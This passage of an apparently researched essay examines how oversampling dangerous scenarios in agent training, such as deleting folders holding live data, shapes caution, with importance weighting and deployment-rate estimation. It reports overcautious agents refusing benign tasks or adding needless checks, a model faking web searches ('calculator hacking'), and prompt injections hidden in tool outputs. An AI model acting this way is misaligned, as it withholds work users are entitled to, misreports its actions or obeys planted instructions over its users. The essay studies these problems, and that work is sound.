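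| Sampling rule | Dangerous share at 60% dangerous failures | Dangerous share at 5% dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| f | 86% | 33% |
| f(1 − f) | 73% | 35% |
| f²(1 − f) | 94% | 21% |
| No rule, counting only usable groups of eight | 63% | 37% |

The last row describes which groups produce updates. Okonkwo and colleagues' proof implies that this shift does not change the objective. The other three rows describe real changes in how often the agent trains on dangerous scenarios.

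The mix changes the best action for the folder that the agent made a minute ago. Its likelihood ratio L is 0.001, so at q = 86% the chance of live data is about 0.6%, and checking is best. At q = 33% the chance is 0.05%, and deleting is best. For an old unlabelled folder, checking is best in both mixes.

As the agent learns to handle danger, q drifts towards the deployment frequency, but it would reach 0.1% only if the failure rate on dangerous scenarios fell to about 0.01%. Progress on ordinary work raises q. If the failure rate on ordinary scenarios fell from 10% to 1% while the rate on dangerous ones stayed at 5%, q would rise from 33% to 83%. Better performance on unrelated spreadsheet tasks could therefore make the agent more cautious about deleting folders.

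### What counts as a failure

The definition of failure matters most for folders that look alike. If the agent checks a share c of old folders, it mishandles the share 1 − c of live ones that it doesn't check. If needless checks also count as failures, it mishandles a share c of the junk ones. When there are equal numbers of live and junk folders to start with, sampling in proportion to f then makes the live share of old folders 1 − c.

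An agent that deletes everything would therefore get only live folders in the next batch and learn to check. Once it checked everything, it would get only junk and learn to delete. The balance point is at c = 99.5%, where 0.5% of the sampled folders hold live data. If the program measures failure rates slowly or takes large steps, the agent may swing back and forth around this point.

Sampling in proportion to f(1 − f) avoids the cycle. Both kinds of folder get the same factor, c(1 − c), so the proportion of live data among old folders stays where the developer set it.

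If needless checks do not count as failures, the junk folders have a failure rate of zero whatever the agent does. Sampling by f then selects only live folders until the agent checks every time, and nothing in training discourages the needless checks. The same happens under GRPO if the reward is pass or fail and a needless check counts as a pass, because every junk group then has equal rewards and only live folders produce updates.

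The problem also affects whole strata. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of ordinary scenarios and 5% of dangerous ones, and eight of the ten percentage points of ordinary failures are needless checks. If the developer stops counting those checks, q rises from 33% to 71%. Needless checks should therefore count as failures. Even then, a plain failure rate treats interrupting a user and losing a folder as equally bad. Weighting failures by regret would give the lost folder 199 times as much influence on the mix, but the reward already includes that difference, so training would count the harm twice.

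### Forgetting

When a curriculum moves on from a scenario, the agent may forget what it learned there. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect from the rest of reinforcement learning. They saved the better-than-average attempts from GRPO runs in six combinations of model and task, covering logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. They then trained fresh copies of each model on the same attempts, either in their original order or shuffled.

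The original order produced more forgetting (the gap between a prompt's best and final success rates) than the shuffled order in all six cases. For Llama3.2-3B on programming, the average gap was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The original order also reached higher peak success rates in every case, so the models had learned the skills and then lost some of them. Some prompts alternated between learned and forgotten.

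Mixing earlier successes into the ordered training reduced forgetting in all six cases but raised the average success rate in only three. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) similarly proposes returning to prompts the model had mastered earlier. Forgetting is another reason to keep a minimum share of dangerous scenarios in training.

Agents may lose caution less easily than these skills. When Plaut trained agents first on safety and then on helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gains. But that experiment measured a general shift towards caution, which an agent could keep while forgetting how to recognise a particular danger.

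### Noisy failure estimates

A curriculum can also react to random error in its failure estimates. Suppose the agent's true failure rate on dangerous episodes is 5%, and the program estimates it from 100 independent attempts. The estimate will usually be between 1% and 9%. If the agent fails 10% of ordinary episodes, sampling by f would set q anywhere from 9% to 47%, even though the agent had not changed.

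Underestimating the failure rate does the most harm. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts. The program would then stop sampling dangerous scenarios and never collect the data to correct the estimate. *Reinforce-Ada* notes that estimates also go out of date because the policy keeps changing.

Methods that reweight by failure rate take several precautions. Feng and colleagues' sampler starts with a count of one success and one failure, gives less weight to old results, and reserves some draws for tasks it has rarely evaluated. *UI-Mate* ignores applications with too few valid attempts or too many software errors, and caps the extra tasks any one application can receive. *AceGRPO* (2026), a paper on machine-learning engineering agents, adds a recency term to its sampling rule because sampling by variance alone can make an agent overfit to a few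 tasks.

A stratum's average failure rate can also hide differences between its scenarios. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted success rate near 50% may describe a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. For example, an agent that deletes every old folder fails half the time in a stratum with equal numbers of live and junk folders. There, f(1 − f) is at its maximum, but if all attempts in a group share a folder, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing. Measuring how often rewards differ within groups is therefore better than calculating it from the stratum's average.

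### Evidence from autonomous driving

Self-driving cars have the same shortage of dangerous experience. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Waymo trained a planner to imitate human drivers. They used data from Waymo's fleet to predict how difficult each situation was, then prioritized the difficult ones. Training on 10% of the data, selected this way, reduced collisions by 15% and improved route adherence by 14% in simulation compared with training on the full dataset. Prioritization probably caused the gain, because a planner trained on an ordinary 10% subset did only about as well as one trained on everything.

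This is good evidence that a planner learns more per example from difficult scenarios. It is weaker evidence about the danger prior, because neither collisions nor route adherence directly measures needless braking. The difficulty scores came from a separate model, not from the planner's current failures, so the training mix did not change as the planner improved.

Another Waymo project, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. It reduced failures in the most challenging scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. That comparison shows the value of adding reinforcement learning in those scenarios, but it doesn't show whether changing the mix of training scenarios helps.

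Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. Simulated drivers learned when to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in. Almost all ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes, so the researchers kept only the safety-critical moments in the training data and joined them together. They tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, with the simulated traffic added by augmented reality. Their method estimated the vehicle's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving would, and importance weights kept the estimate unbiased by correcting for the extra danger. The vehicle's driving software did not change during the tests, though, so the speed-up may not carry over to training.

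### Correcting with logged probabilities

An agent developer can make the same correction by recording how likely the sampler was to choose each scenario. The importance weight then uses P_t(x), the probability of choosing scenario x at step t, in place of the fixed P_mix(x).

The sampler can depend on everything that happened before step t. As long as the program fixes P_t before drawing the scenario, each weighted update is correct on average for the current policy, even though the scenario mix keeps changing. *Actor-Curator* (2026) proves a similar result and uses weights of this form to train the sampler. As with any scenario weight, GRPO has to apply the weight after normalizing the rewards.

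When q falls from 86% to 33%, the weight on a dangerous episode rises from 0.0012 to 0.003, while the weight on an ordinary one falls from about 7 to 1.5. A single weight based on the average mix over the whole run would be wrong at both the start and the end. Ordinary episodes have large weights early on because only about 73 of the 512 episodes in a batch are ordinary. Keeping at least half of each batch ordinary would limit those weights to 2.

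The program has to log the probability it actually used, after applying any minimum shares, caps or rules against repeating a task. Dynamic sampling needs no further correction if replacements come from the whole mix. If each stratum has its own quota of usable groups, the developer should also multiply each group's weight by the share of generated groups in its stratum that were usable.

A developer could raise β gradually, as Schaul and colleagues did, so that the agent gets stronger practice on the oversampled scenarios early in training and sees deployment frequencies by the end. The last stage matters for the folder agent because, at k = 500, the effective share of live data among old folders stays above 0.5% until β reaches about 0.74. If training stopped before then, the agent would have learned to check every old folder.

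## Estimating how often dangerous situations occur in deployment

The importance weight is the rate at which a dangerous scenario occurs in deployment divided by the rate at which training samples it. The training program can log the sampling rate, but the developer has to measure the deployment rate, which the folder example assumed was p = 0.001. Real rates that low are hard to measure because a modest sample may contain no dangerous cases, and an automated detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

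### Choosing a unit

A developer can count danger per tool call, per user request or per session, and the figure can change a hundredfold with the choice. When Anthropic found that 0.8% of agent actions looked irreversible, it was counting tool calls. *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* gives an idea of how many calls a request involves. *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026) describes a public dataset with about 355,000 tool calls for 63,000 user prompts, or 5.6 calls per prompt. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the share of prompts leading to at least one irreversible action would be

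$$1-(1-0.008)^{5.6}\approx 4.4\%$$

For a session of 200 calls, the same formula gives 80%.

Real calls are not independent. A 200-call session contains 1.6 irreversible actions on average, but if these actions come in runs of 16, only 10% of sessions contain any. Converting a rate per call into a rate per session therefore requires knowing which calls belong to the same session, and Anthropic had no reliable way to link requests from its customers' agents into sessions. Sampling by call also gives long sessions more weight. If 90 sessions have five calls each and ten have 200, the ten long sessions account for 82% of calls.

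For importance weights, frequencies should be counted per episode, because the training program here draws whole episodes from the training mix. The denominator also has to cover the same kind of task as the training mix. Suppose 1% of all sessions are disk cleanups, and live data turns up in one cleanup in 1,000, or one session in 100,000. If a developer trained only on cleanups but used the rate for all sessions, the weight on dangerous episodes would be 100 times too small. The agent would then delete even folders with a production label without checking them, because the label's likelihood ratio of 500 would not quite justify a check.

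### Dangerous situations and bad behaviour

The weights depend on p, the rate at which an agent encounters live data in deployment, not on how often it destroys that data. If an agent destroys data in only 1% of the live folders it encounters, a developer who used the rate of destruction as p would make p 100 times too low.

The harm rate also falls as agents improve, while the share of folders with live data stays the same. If a developer kept resetting the weights to the latest harm rate, each careful agent would lead to a less careful successor.

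Collections of incidents cannot provide an estimate of p either, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without a report, and users have nothing to report when an agent handles live data correctly. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems. Both are good sources of ideas for training scenarios.

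### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic drew its 0.8% figure from 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Its model Claude scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster. One of the riskiest clusters, with an average of 6.0, consisted of attempts to plant backdoors that leak secret access keys.

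Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters came from evaluations. Claude's labels do not separate evaluations from real work, so counting these clusters would overstate the danger in deployment. But Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few customers or calls, which could hide rare dangers. It treats the risk scores as comparative, so a developer cannot obtain p by counting the calls above some score.

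The 0.8% figure has a random sampling error of only about 0.02 percentage points because the sample contains nearly a million calls. Labelling errors could distort it much more. If Claude mislabelled 0.4% of reversible actions as irreversible, about half of that 0.8% would be false positives. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying records.

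The 0.8% also describes actions that agents took, including harmless ones, and leaves out cases where an agent avoided a dangerous deletion by asking first. The share of dangerous situations could therefore be higher or lower. The sample covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares two ways of supervising the company's coding agent, using sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated checker reviewed actions. Because the comparison included only flagged sessions, neither figure applies to sessions in general.

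The same article reports that the checker blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto. False alarms alone could produce that figure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session with 26 calls would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

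### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tried to predict how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. They take a uniform sample of recent conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
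3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Automated graders count how often each known kind occurs, and this rate becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the rate in real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates and reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

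One comparison was between the simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. These prompts are like an enriched mix without importance weights, and the failure rate on them can move in the opposite direction from the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses.

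A simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It was more useful where behaviour changed, with a smaller error than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been too low by a factor of about three.

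Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools responded. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

#### What carries over to dangerous situations

A developer who wants to know how often dangerous situations occur can sample tasks without generating new responses. A grader judges whether each sampled task was dangerous, regardless of what the agent did next. This avoids the simulation errors behind the worst forecasts, but changes in what users ask for can still make the estimate wrong. If those changes caused a 2.5-fold error in the folder example, the true rate could be 0.25% when the estimate is 0.1%, which is still below the 0.5% at which checking an old folder becomes worthwhile.

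The method works less well when danger appears partway through a task. For example, a conversation cut off at the user's request to free disk space does not show which folders the agent will find. When the agent itself creates the danger, a new model may also act differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues addressed part of this problem using about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, along with the full state of the code. They used a language model to simulate the tools, giving it access to that code and to records of past tool responses. When a second model was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

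Developers without their own records can start from public ones, though their estimates will be somewhat less accurate. Estimates from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Williams and colleagues caution that public data would need to be tested separately for agents.

### Danger that the records do not show

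If an agent deletes an old folder without looking inside, the logs don't show whether the data was still in use. The developer might learn of the loss if the user complains, but some users will not notice for months. Hidden dangers like this matter most for choosing weights, and ordinary logs are least reliable for estimating how often they occur.

One remedy is to check a random sample of folders with the user, including folders the agent would normally delete. Suppose the developer does this for 3,000 cleanups and finds live data in three. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.29%. The whole interval is below 0.5%, so the agent should delete old folders without checking. The sample requires 3,000 checks once, while an agent that wrongly checks every old folder makes as many every 3,000 cleanups.

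The agent has to ask about a random sample of old folders, because those that look suspicious are more likely to contain live data than old folders in general. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds changes for later approval. With a system like this, a developer could get similar evidence with fewer interruptions by counting the deletions that users reject. That count would miss live folders whose owners approved the deletion by mistake.

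### What a small sample can show

Finding no danger in a sample does not mean that p is zero. If each of n sessions independently has probability p of being dangerous, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the sample:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 200 cleanups contains no live data, p could still be as high as 1.5%, so the developer cannot tell from it whether deleting old folders is right. If a sample of 600 contains none, the upper limit falls to 0.5%. But even if the true rate is only 0.1%, a sample of 600 has a 45% chance of containing at least one live folder, and the developer would then need a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

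The formula assumes that sessions are independent. If 3,000 cleanups come from 30 companies, and each company either keeps live data in old folders or does not, the sample is closer to 30 observations than 3,000. The limit would then be about 10% instead of 0.1%. Sampling more companies, with fewer sessions from each, reduces this problem.

A developer also needs a single number to put in the weight. Using zero would give every dangerous episode a weight of zero, so the agent would learn nothing from them. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half an event to the count:

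$$\hat p=\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

K is the number of events and N the sample size. With no events in 200 cleanups, this gives about 0.25%.

Finding an unforeseen kind of danger takes more data than limiting the possible rate of a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any. With about 700,000 conversations, they could reliably detect only kinds that occurred at least once in 35,000 conversations, or about 20 times in the sample on average. For a known danger with a perfect detector, finding no cases in the same sample would set an upper limit of about one in 230,000 on its rate.

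### Correcting for detector errors

Nobody can read a million sessions, so developers use automated detectors. A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of dangerous sessions it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of safe sessions it leaves unflagged. The share of all sessions it flags is then

$$r=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.1% of sessions are dangerous. The detector flags 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999, or 1.09%, of sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it flags nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 100 safe ones.

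A developer who used 1.09% as p would overestimate how often dangerous episodes occur by a factor of 11. In the folder example, the weight on a dangerous episode would be 0.054 instead of 0.005. The expected loss from deleting an old folder would appear to be 0.0109 × 200 = 2.2, which is more than the penalty of 1 for checking. The agent would therefore learn to check every old folder. Even a detector that seems very accurate can undo the benefit of importance weights in this way.

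Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{r-(1-c)}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.0109-0.01}{0.89}\approx 0.001$$

The correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, 1 − c. If that rate were 0.6% instead of 1%, the same 1.09% flag rate would imply p ≈ 0.55%, enough to justify checking. If it were 1.2%, the formula would give a negative estimate. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, a developer needs about 38,000 sessions known to be safe. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

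Estimating how often dangerous actions occur from an automated checker's flags is hard, as Anthropic's published error rates show. Anthropic tested an early version of its checker and measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real dangerous actions. Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous. The checker would flag about 0.41% of calls, and only 2% of those flags would be correct. With sampling error alone, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.29% to 0.54%. After correcting for the checker's errors, the estimated share of dangerous calls could therefore be anything from zero to 0.14%, which is 14 times the true share. The checker is still useful for blocking actions, because the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm.

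Reviewing the flagged sessions by hand is more reliable than subtracting false alarms. In the first example, a reviewer would read 109 of the 10,000 sessions and confirm nine as dangerous. Dividing by the sensitivity gives 9/0.9 = 10 dangerous sessions, or 0.1%, without using the detector's false-alarm rate. With only nine confirmed cases, the 95% interval is about 0.05% to 0.19%, which is precise enough for the old folder.

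This estimate relies on the detector's measured sensitivity, but the detector may miss kinds of danger that were absent from its test. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. Each sampled session represents many others, so it gets a larger weight in the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, in which the developer samples risky conversations more often and then corrects for the bias. The developer would then use importance weights to measure p as well as to train the agent.

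### Extrapolating to rarer events

Even a large sample may contain no examples of the worst events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts these events from queries that come close to causing them. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a model responds to the query with a particular harmful behaviour. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in one attempt may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which repeated sampling or the model's output probabilities can reveal.

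Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, it follows a power law on a logarithmic scale:

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-a}$$

They fit C and a to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and use the curve to predict Q for a larger number of queries. For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. Increasing n tenfold reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would have an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance of causing the behaviour.

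Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found a similar approach reliable on a smaller scale, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%.

Both methods forecast a model's behaviour and do not directly estimate how often folders hold live data. Each folder either holds live data or does not, so it has no small probability to extrapolate. A tenfold error would also be too large, since it could move the estimate of p from 0.1% to 1% and change which action seems best.

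The same mathematics could help forecast the size of a loss, which varies continuously. Suppose that among 1,000 deletions, ten would destroy more than an hour's work and one would destroy more than ten hours' work. If the pattern continued, about one in 10,000 would destroy more than 100 hours' work. A developer could use this forecast to set penalties or decide which severe scenarios to build.

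Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. A curve fitted to past sessions also cannot predict a danger that a new tool introduces.

### When usage changes

The rate of dangerous situations in deployment is unlikely to stay constant for long. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 published agent tools, estimates that action-taking tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study relies partly on download records, which do not show whether an agent ever calls a tool. If action-taking tools were the only ones that could delete data, and nothing else changed, the rate of dangerous deletions would have risen by a factor of about 2.4.

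Tasks are changing too. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Its autonomy study found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it. Still, p may rise as people come to trust an agent with more valuable work.

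Recent data usually gives better estimates. In OpenAI's study, rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the latest conversations would have improved their forecasts.

For very rare dangers, a short window contains too few cases. If users request 700 cleanups a week and one in 1,000 involves live data, about half of weeks will have none. A developer could estimate p, the share of cleanups that involve live data, from several months of data and use more recent data to track quantities that change faster, such as the share of sessions that involve cleanups. If p seems stable, only the weight on the cleanup stratum as a whole needs frequent updates.

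### Choosing weights when p is uncertain

A developer will usually end up with a range for p and should first work out whether the range matters. The agent should check when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold, and an error in p changes that threshold by about the same factor. If p is between 0.05% and 0.2%, the threshold is between about 10 and 2.5. The old folder, with a likelihood ratio of 1, is below this range, and the folder with a production label, at 500, is above it. Any weight based on the range for p therefore leads to the right action for either folder. Only folders with ratios between 2.5 and 10 need a better estimate of p.

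When the range does affect the decision, the average of the plausible values is the right number to use, because the average reward changes in a straight line with p:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p\,R_d+(1-p)\,R_s\big]=\mathbb{E}[p]\,R_d+\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)R_s$$

R_d and R_s are the policy's average rewards in dangerous and safe episodes. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 2.5%. If p were 0.1%, the agent should delete old folders without checking. But the average of p is 0.58%, which gives an expected loss of 1.16 per deletion, so the agent should check until the developer knows more. If p is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0.01% and 1% on a logarithmic scale, its average is about 0.21%, roughly twice the scale's midpoint of 0.1%.

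Using the top of the range instead would make the agent more cautious when the developer has less data. If 200 cleanups found no live data, the upper limit of 1.5% would lead the agent to check every old folder, while the smoothed estimate of 0.25% would lead it to delete them without checking. It is better to build extra protection against rare losses into the reward.

More measurement may be worthwhile when the plausible values of p lie on both sides of 0.5%. In the example where p averages 0.58%, the agent checks every old folder, for a loss of 1 each time. If the developer knew p, the agent would delete folders when p was 0.1% and check them when it was 2.5%, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. Knowing p would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.64 per folder. A random sample of 600 checks would distinguish the two values well, since it would contain about 15 live folders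 at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. The agent would be checking those folders anyway, so the developer would only need to record the results.

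## Whether enriched training makes tool-using agents overcautious

In theory, an agent trained on an enriched mix without importance weights should check too often in ambiguous situations during ordinary work. There is less evidence that real agents do this. Researchers have found overcautious agents, but some of those agents had received no new training, and several recent agents are not cautious enough.

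### What the argument has to show

The argument has three premises:

1. The enriched mix raises the agent's danger prior, which is the probability of danger that its behaviour implies before it has seen specific evidence.
2. The agent keeps this prior in deployment.
3. The raised prior makes the agent check or refuse more often than the avoided harm can justify.

To show that the training mix raises an agent's prior for danger, researchers would have to train agents on the same scenarios with the same rewards and change only how often the dangerous scenarios appear. Agents that saw more dangerous scenarios should then check old unlabelled folders more often than the other agents, but handle clear cases the same way. A high share of dangerous scenarios in the mix isn't enough evidence, because importance weights may have cancelled its effect, or the agent may have learned one fixed habit,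 like the Qwen3-8B agent that tested a file's format every time regardless of the penalties.

Only observations from outside the training environment can show that the prior survives. Later training on ordinary tasks could lower it. A capable agent could also learn that danger is common in scenarios that look like tests and rare elsewhere.

Whether an agent checks too often depends on the burden of checking and the harm from mistakes, as well as the number of checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks users before it runs commands or modifies files, and Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests. If each of the remaining 7% prevented a loss like the one in the folder example, the requests would easily be worth making, since a check there is worthwhile even when only 0.5% of folders hold live data. However, users may reject a request for reasons unrelated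 to danger, or approve a harmful one without reading it. The requests also come from a rule built into the product, so the approval rate is weak evidence of what the model learned.

Anthropic describes another problem, approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention. Needless checks therefore make the useful ones less effective. Suppose a tired user notices only half of the mistaken deletions. A check on a folder with live data then saves an average of 100 instead of 200, so checking is worthwhile only when the chance of live data is above 1%.

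The size of the problem also depends on how many real folders are ambiguous. The best agent for the enriched mix and the best agent for deployment act differently only on folders with a likelihood ratio between 0.02 and 5. The enriched agent makes about 30 extra checks per 1,000 folders if 3% of real folders fall in that range, and about 600 if 60% do.

### Changing the share of safety data

Early evidence came from chat models. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) reports fine-tuning LLaMA on ordinary instructions plus varying numbers of safety examples. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the model substantially safer and had little effect on standard benchmarks. Models trained on too many safety examples refused harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones.

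The experiment changed several things at once, so although the result looks like the effect the argument predicts, it could have another cause. The model learned by imitating example answers, so each additional safety example both made harmful requests more common in the training data and gave the model another cautious answer to copy. A reinforcement-learning agent has no example answers to copy and learns to check only if checking earns more reward.

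The harmless requests also fit the theory poorly, because more danger in training should not change the best response to a request that is clearly harmless to anyone who understands it. The refusals therefore suggest that LLaMA relied on surface resemblance to dangerous requests. A raised prior may also have contributed if LLaMA could not tell the two kinds of request apart, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

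These experiments on agents, including Plaut's and Dong and colleagues', also did not isolate the effect of how often danger occurs. Experiments in which people searched for rare targets come closer, but they did not involve AI agents.

### MOSAIC

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* introduced MOSAIC, a method from Microsoft Research for training agents to make safety decisions explicitly. On each turn, the agent writes a plan and can add a separate safety check. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives a final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the episode.

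The training program runs each task four times. Another language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one or declares a tie. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point, so an attempt can earn up to three points from these comparisons. It can earn up to two more for correct formatting, and it loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens. GRPO then uses these totals to update the agent.

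The tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench and take place in 349 simulated environments. Some contain malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Dangerous situations are almost certainly far more common in this benchmark than in ordinary work. If an enriched mix always made agents more cautious, all four models should have refused more harmless tasks after training. The researchers tested this on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with benign ones that differ only in intent.

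| Model | Benign tasks refused, before | Benign tasks refused, after | Harmful tasks refused, before | Harmful tasks refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 15% | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 13% | 23% | 86% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 34% | 39% | 98% | 98% |

Refusals of benign tasks rose in three models but fell by more than half in Phi-4. Phi-4 also became easier to manipulate. The success rate of malicious instructions rose from 19% to 28% when they were in the user's prompt, and from 28% to 39% when they were hidden in tool outputs. Phi-4's original training may have led it to expect danger more often than it occurs in MOSAIC's tasks. The judge may also have penalized its needless refusals. Because all four models trained on the same tasks, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, or what a different share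 of dangerous tasks would have done.

The smaller changes could be due to chance, because most of these results come from a single training run per model. When the researchers repeated the Qwen2.5-7B run six times with identical settings, the share of harmful tasks the model refused ranged from 75% to 94%.

An agent can also refuse more tasks that resemble harmful ones while completing more ordinary work. After training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused more of AgentHarm's benign tasks, but its completion rate on the ordinary tasks in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, rose from 44% to 85%. Its turns also became about a quarter as long. Completion rates measure competence as well as caution, so a developer who tracked only completion would have missed the extra refusals.

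### Overcaution without new training

The same study compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool. With these additions, refusals of AgentHarm's benign tasks rose from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5, while refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for both. The study trained neither model, so a new training mix cannot explain the increases.

Without the additions, the models had no refusal tool, so part of the rise may come from having a new way to refuse. OpenAI had also trained both models for safety long before the experiment, and the instructions may have brought out an existing high prior for danger. Even so, overcaution of this size can appear without enriched agent training, so a developer who observes it cannot assume that the training mix caused it.

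The needless refusals occurred mostly in tasks that resembled harmful ones. On Agent Security Bench's ordinary tasks, the completion rate rose from 89% to 93% for GPT-4o and from 98% to 99% for GPT-5.

The format of an agent's reasoning can also affect how often it refuses tasks. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same tasks without the separate safety check. This version refused 7% of benign tasks and 59% of harmful ones, compared with 15% and 87% for the version with the check. The difference on harmful tasks was larger than the variation between repeated runs.

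Instructions may also explain some of the caution in newer agents. The section "Keep caution from piling up" in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is for developers whose agents request unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Its remedies mostly change what the agent reads, such as by deleting lines from its instructions or notes. This fits the idea that caution can accumulate from many separate warnings, although a high prior from training could make a model more sensitive to each one.

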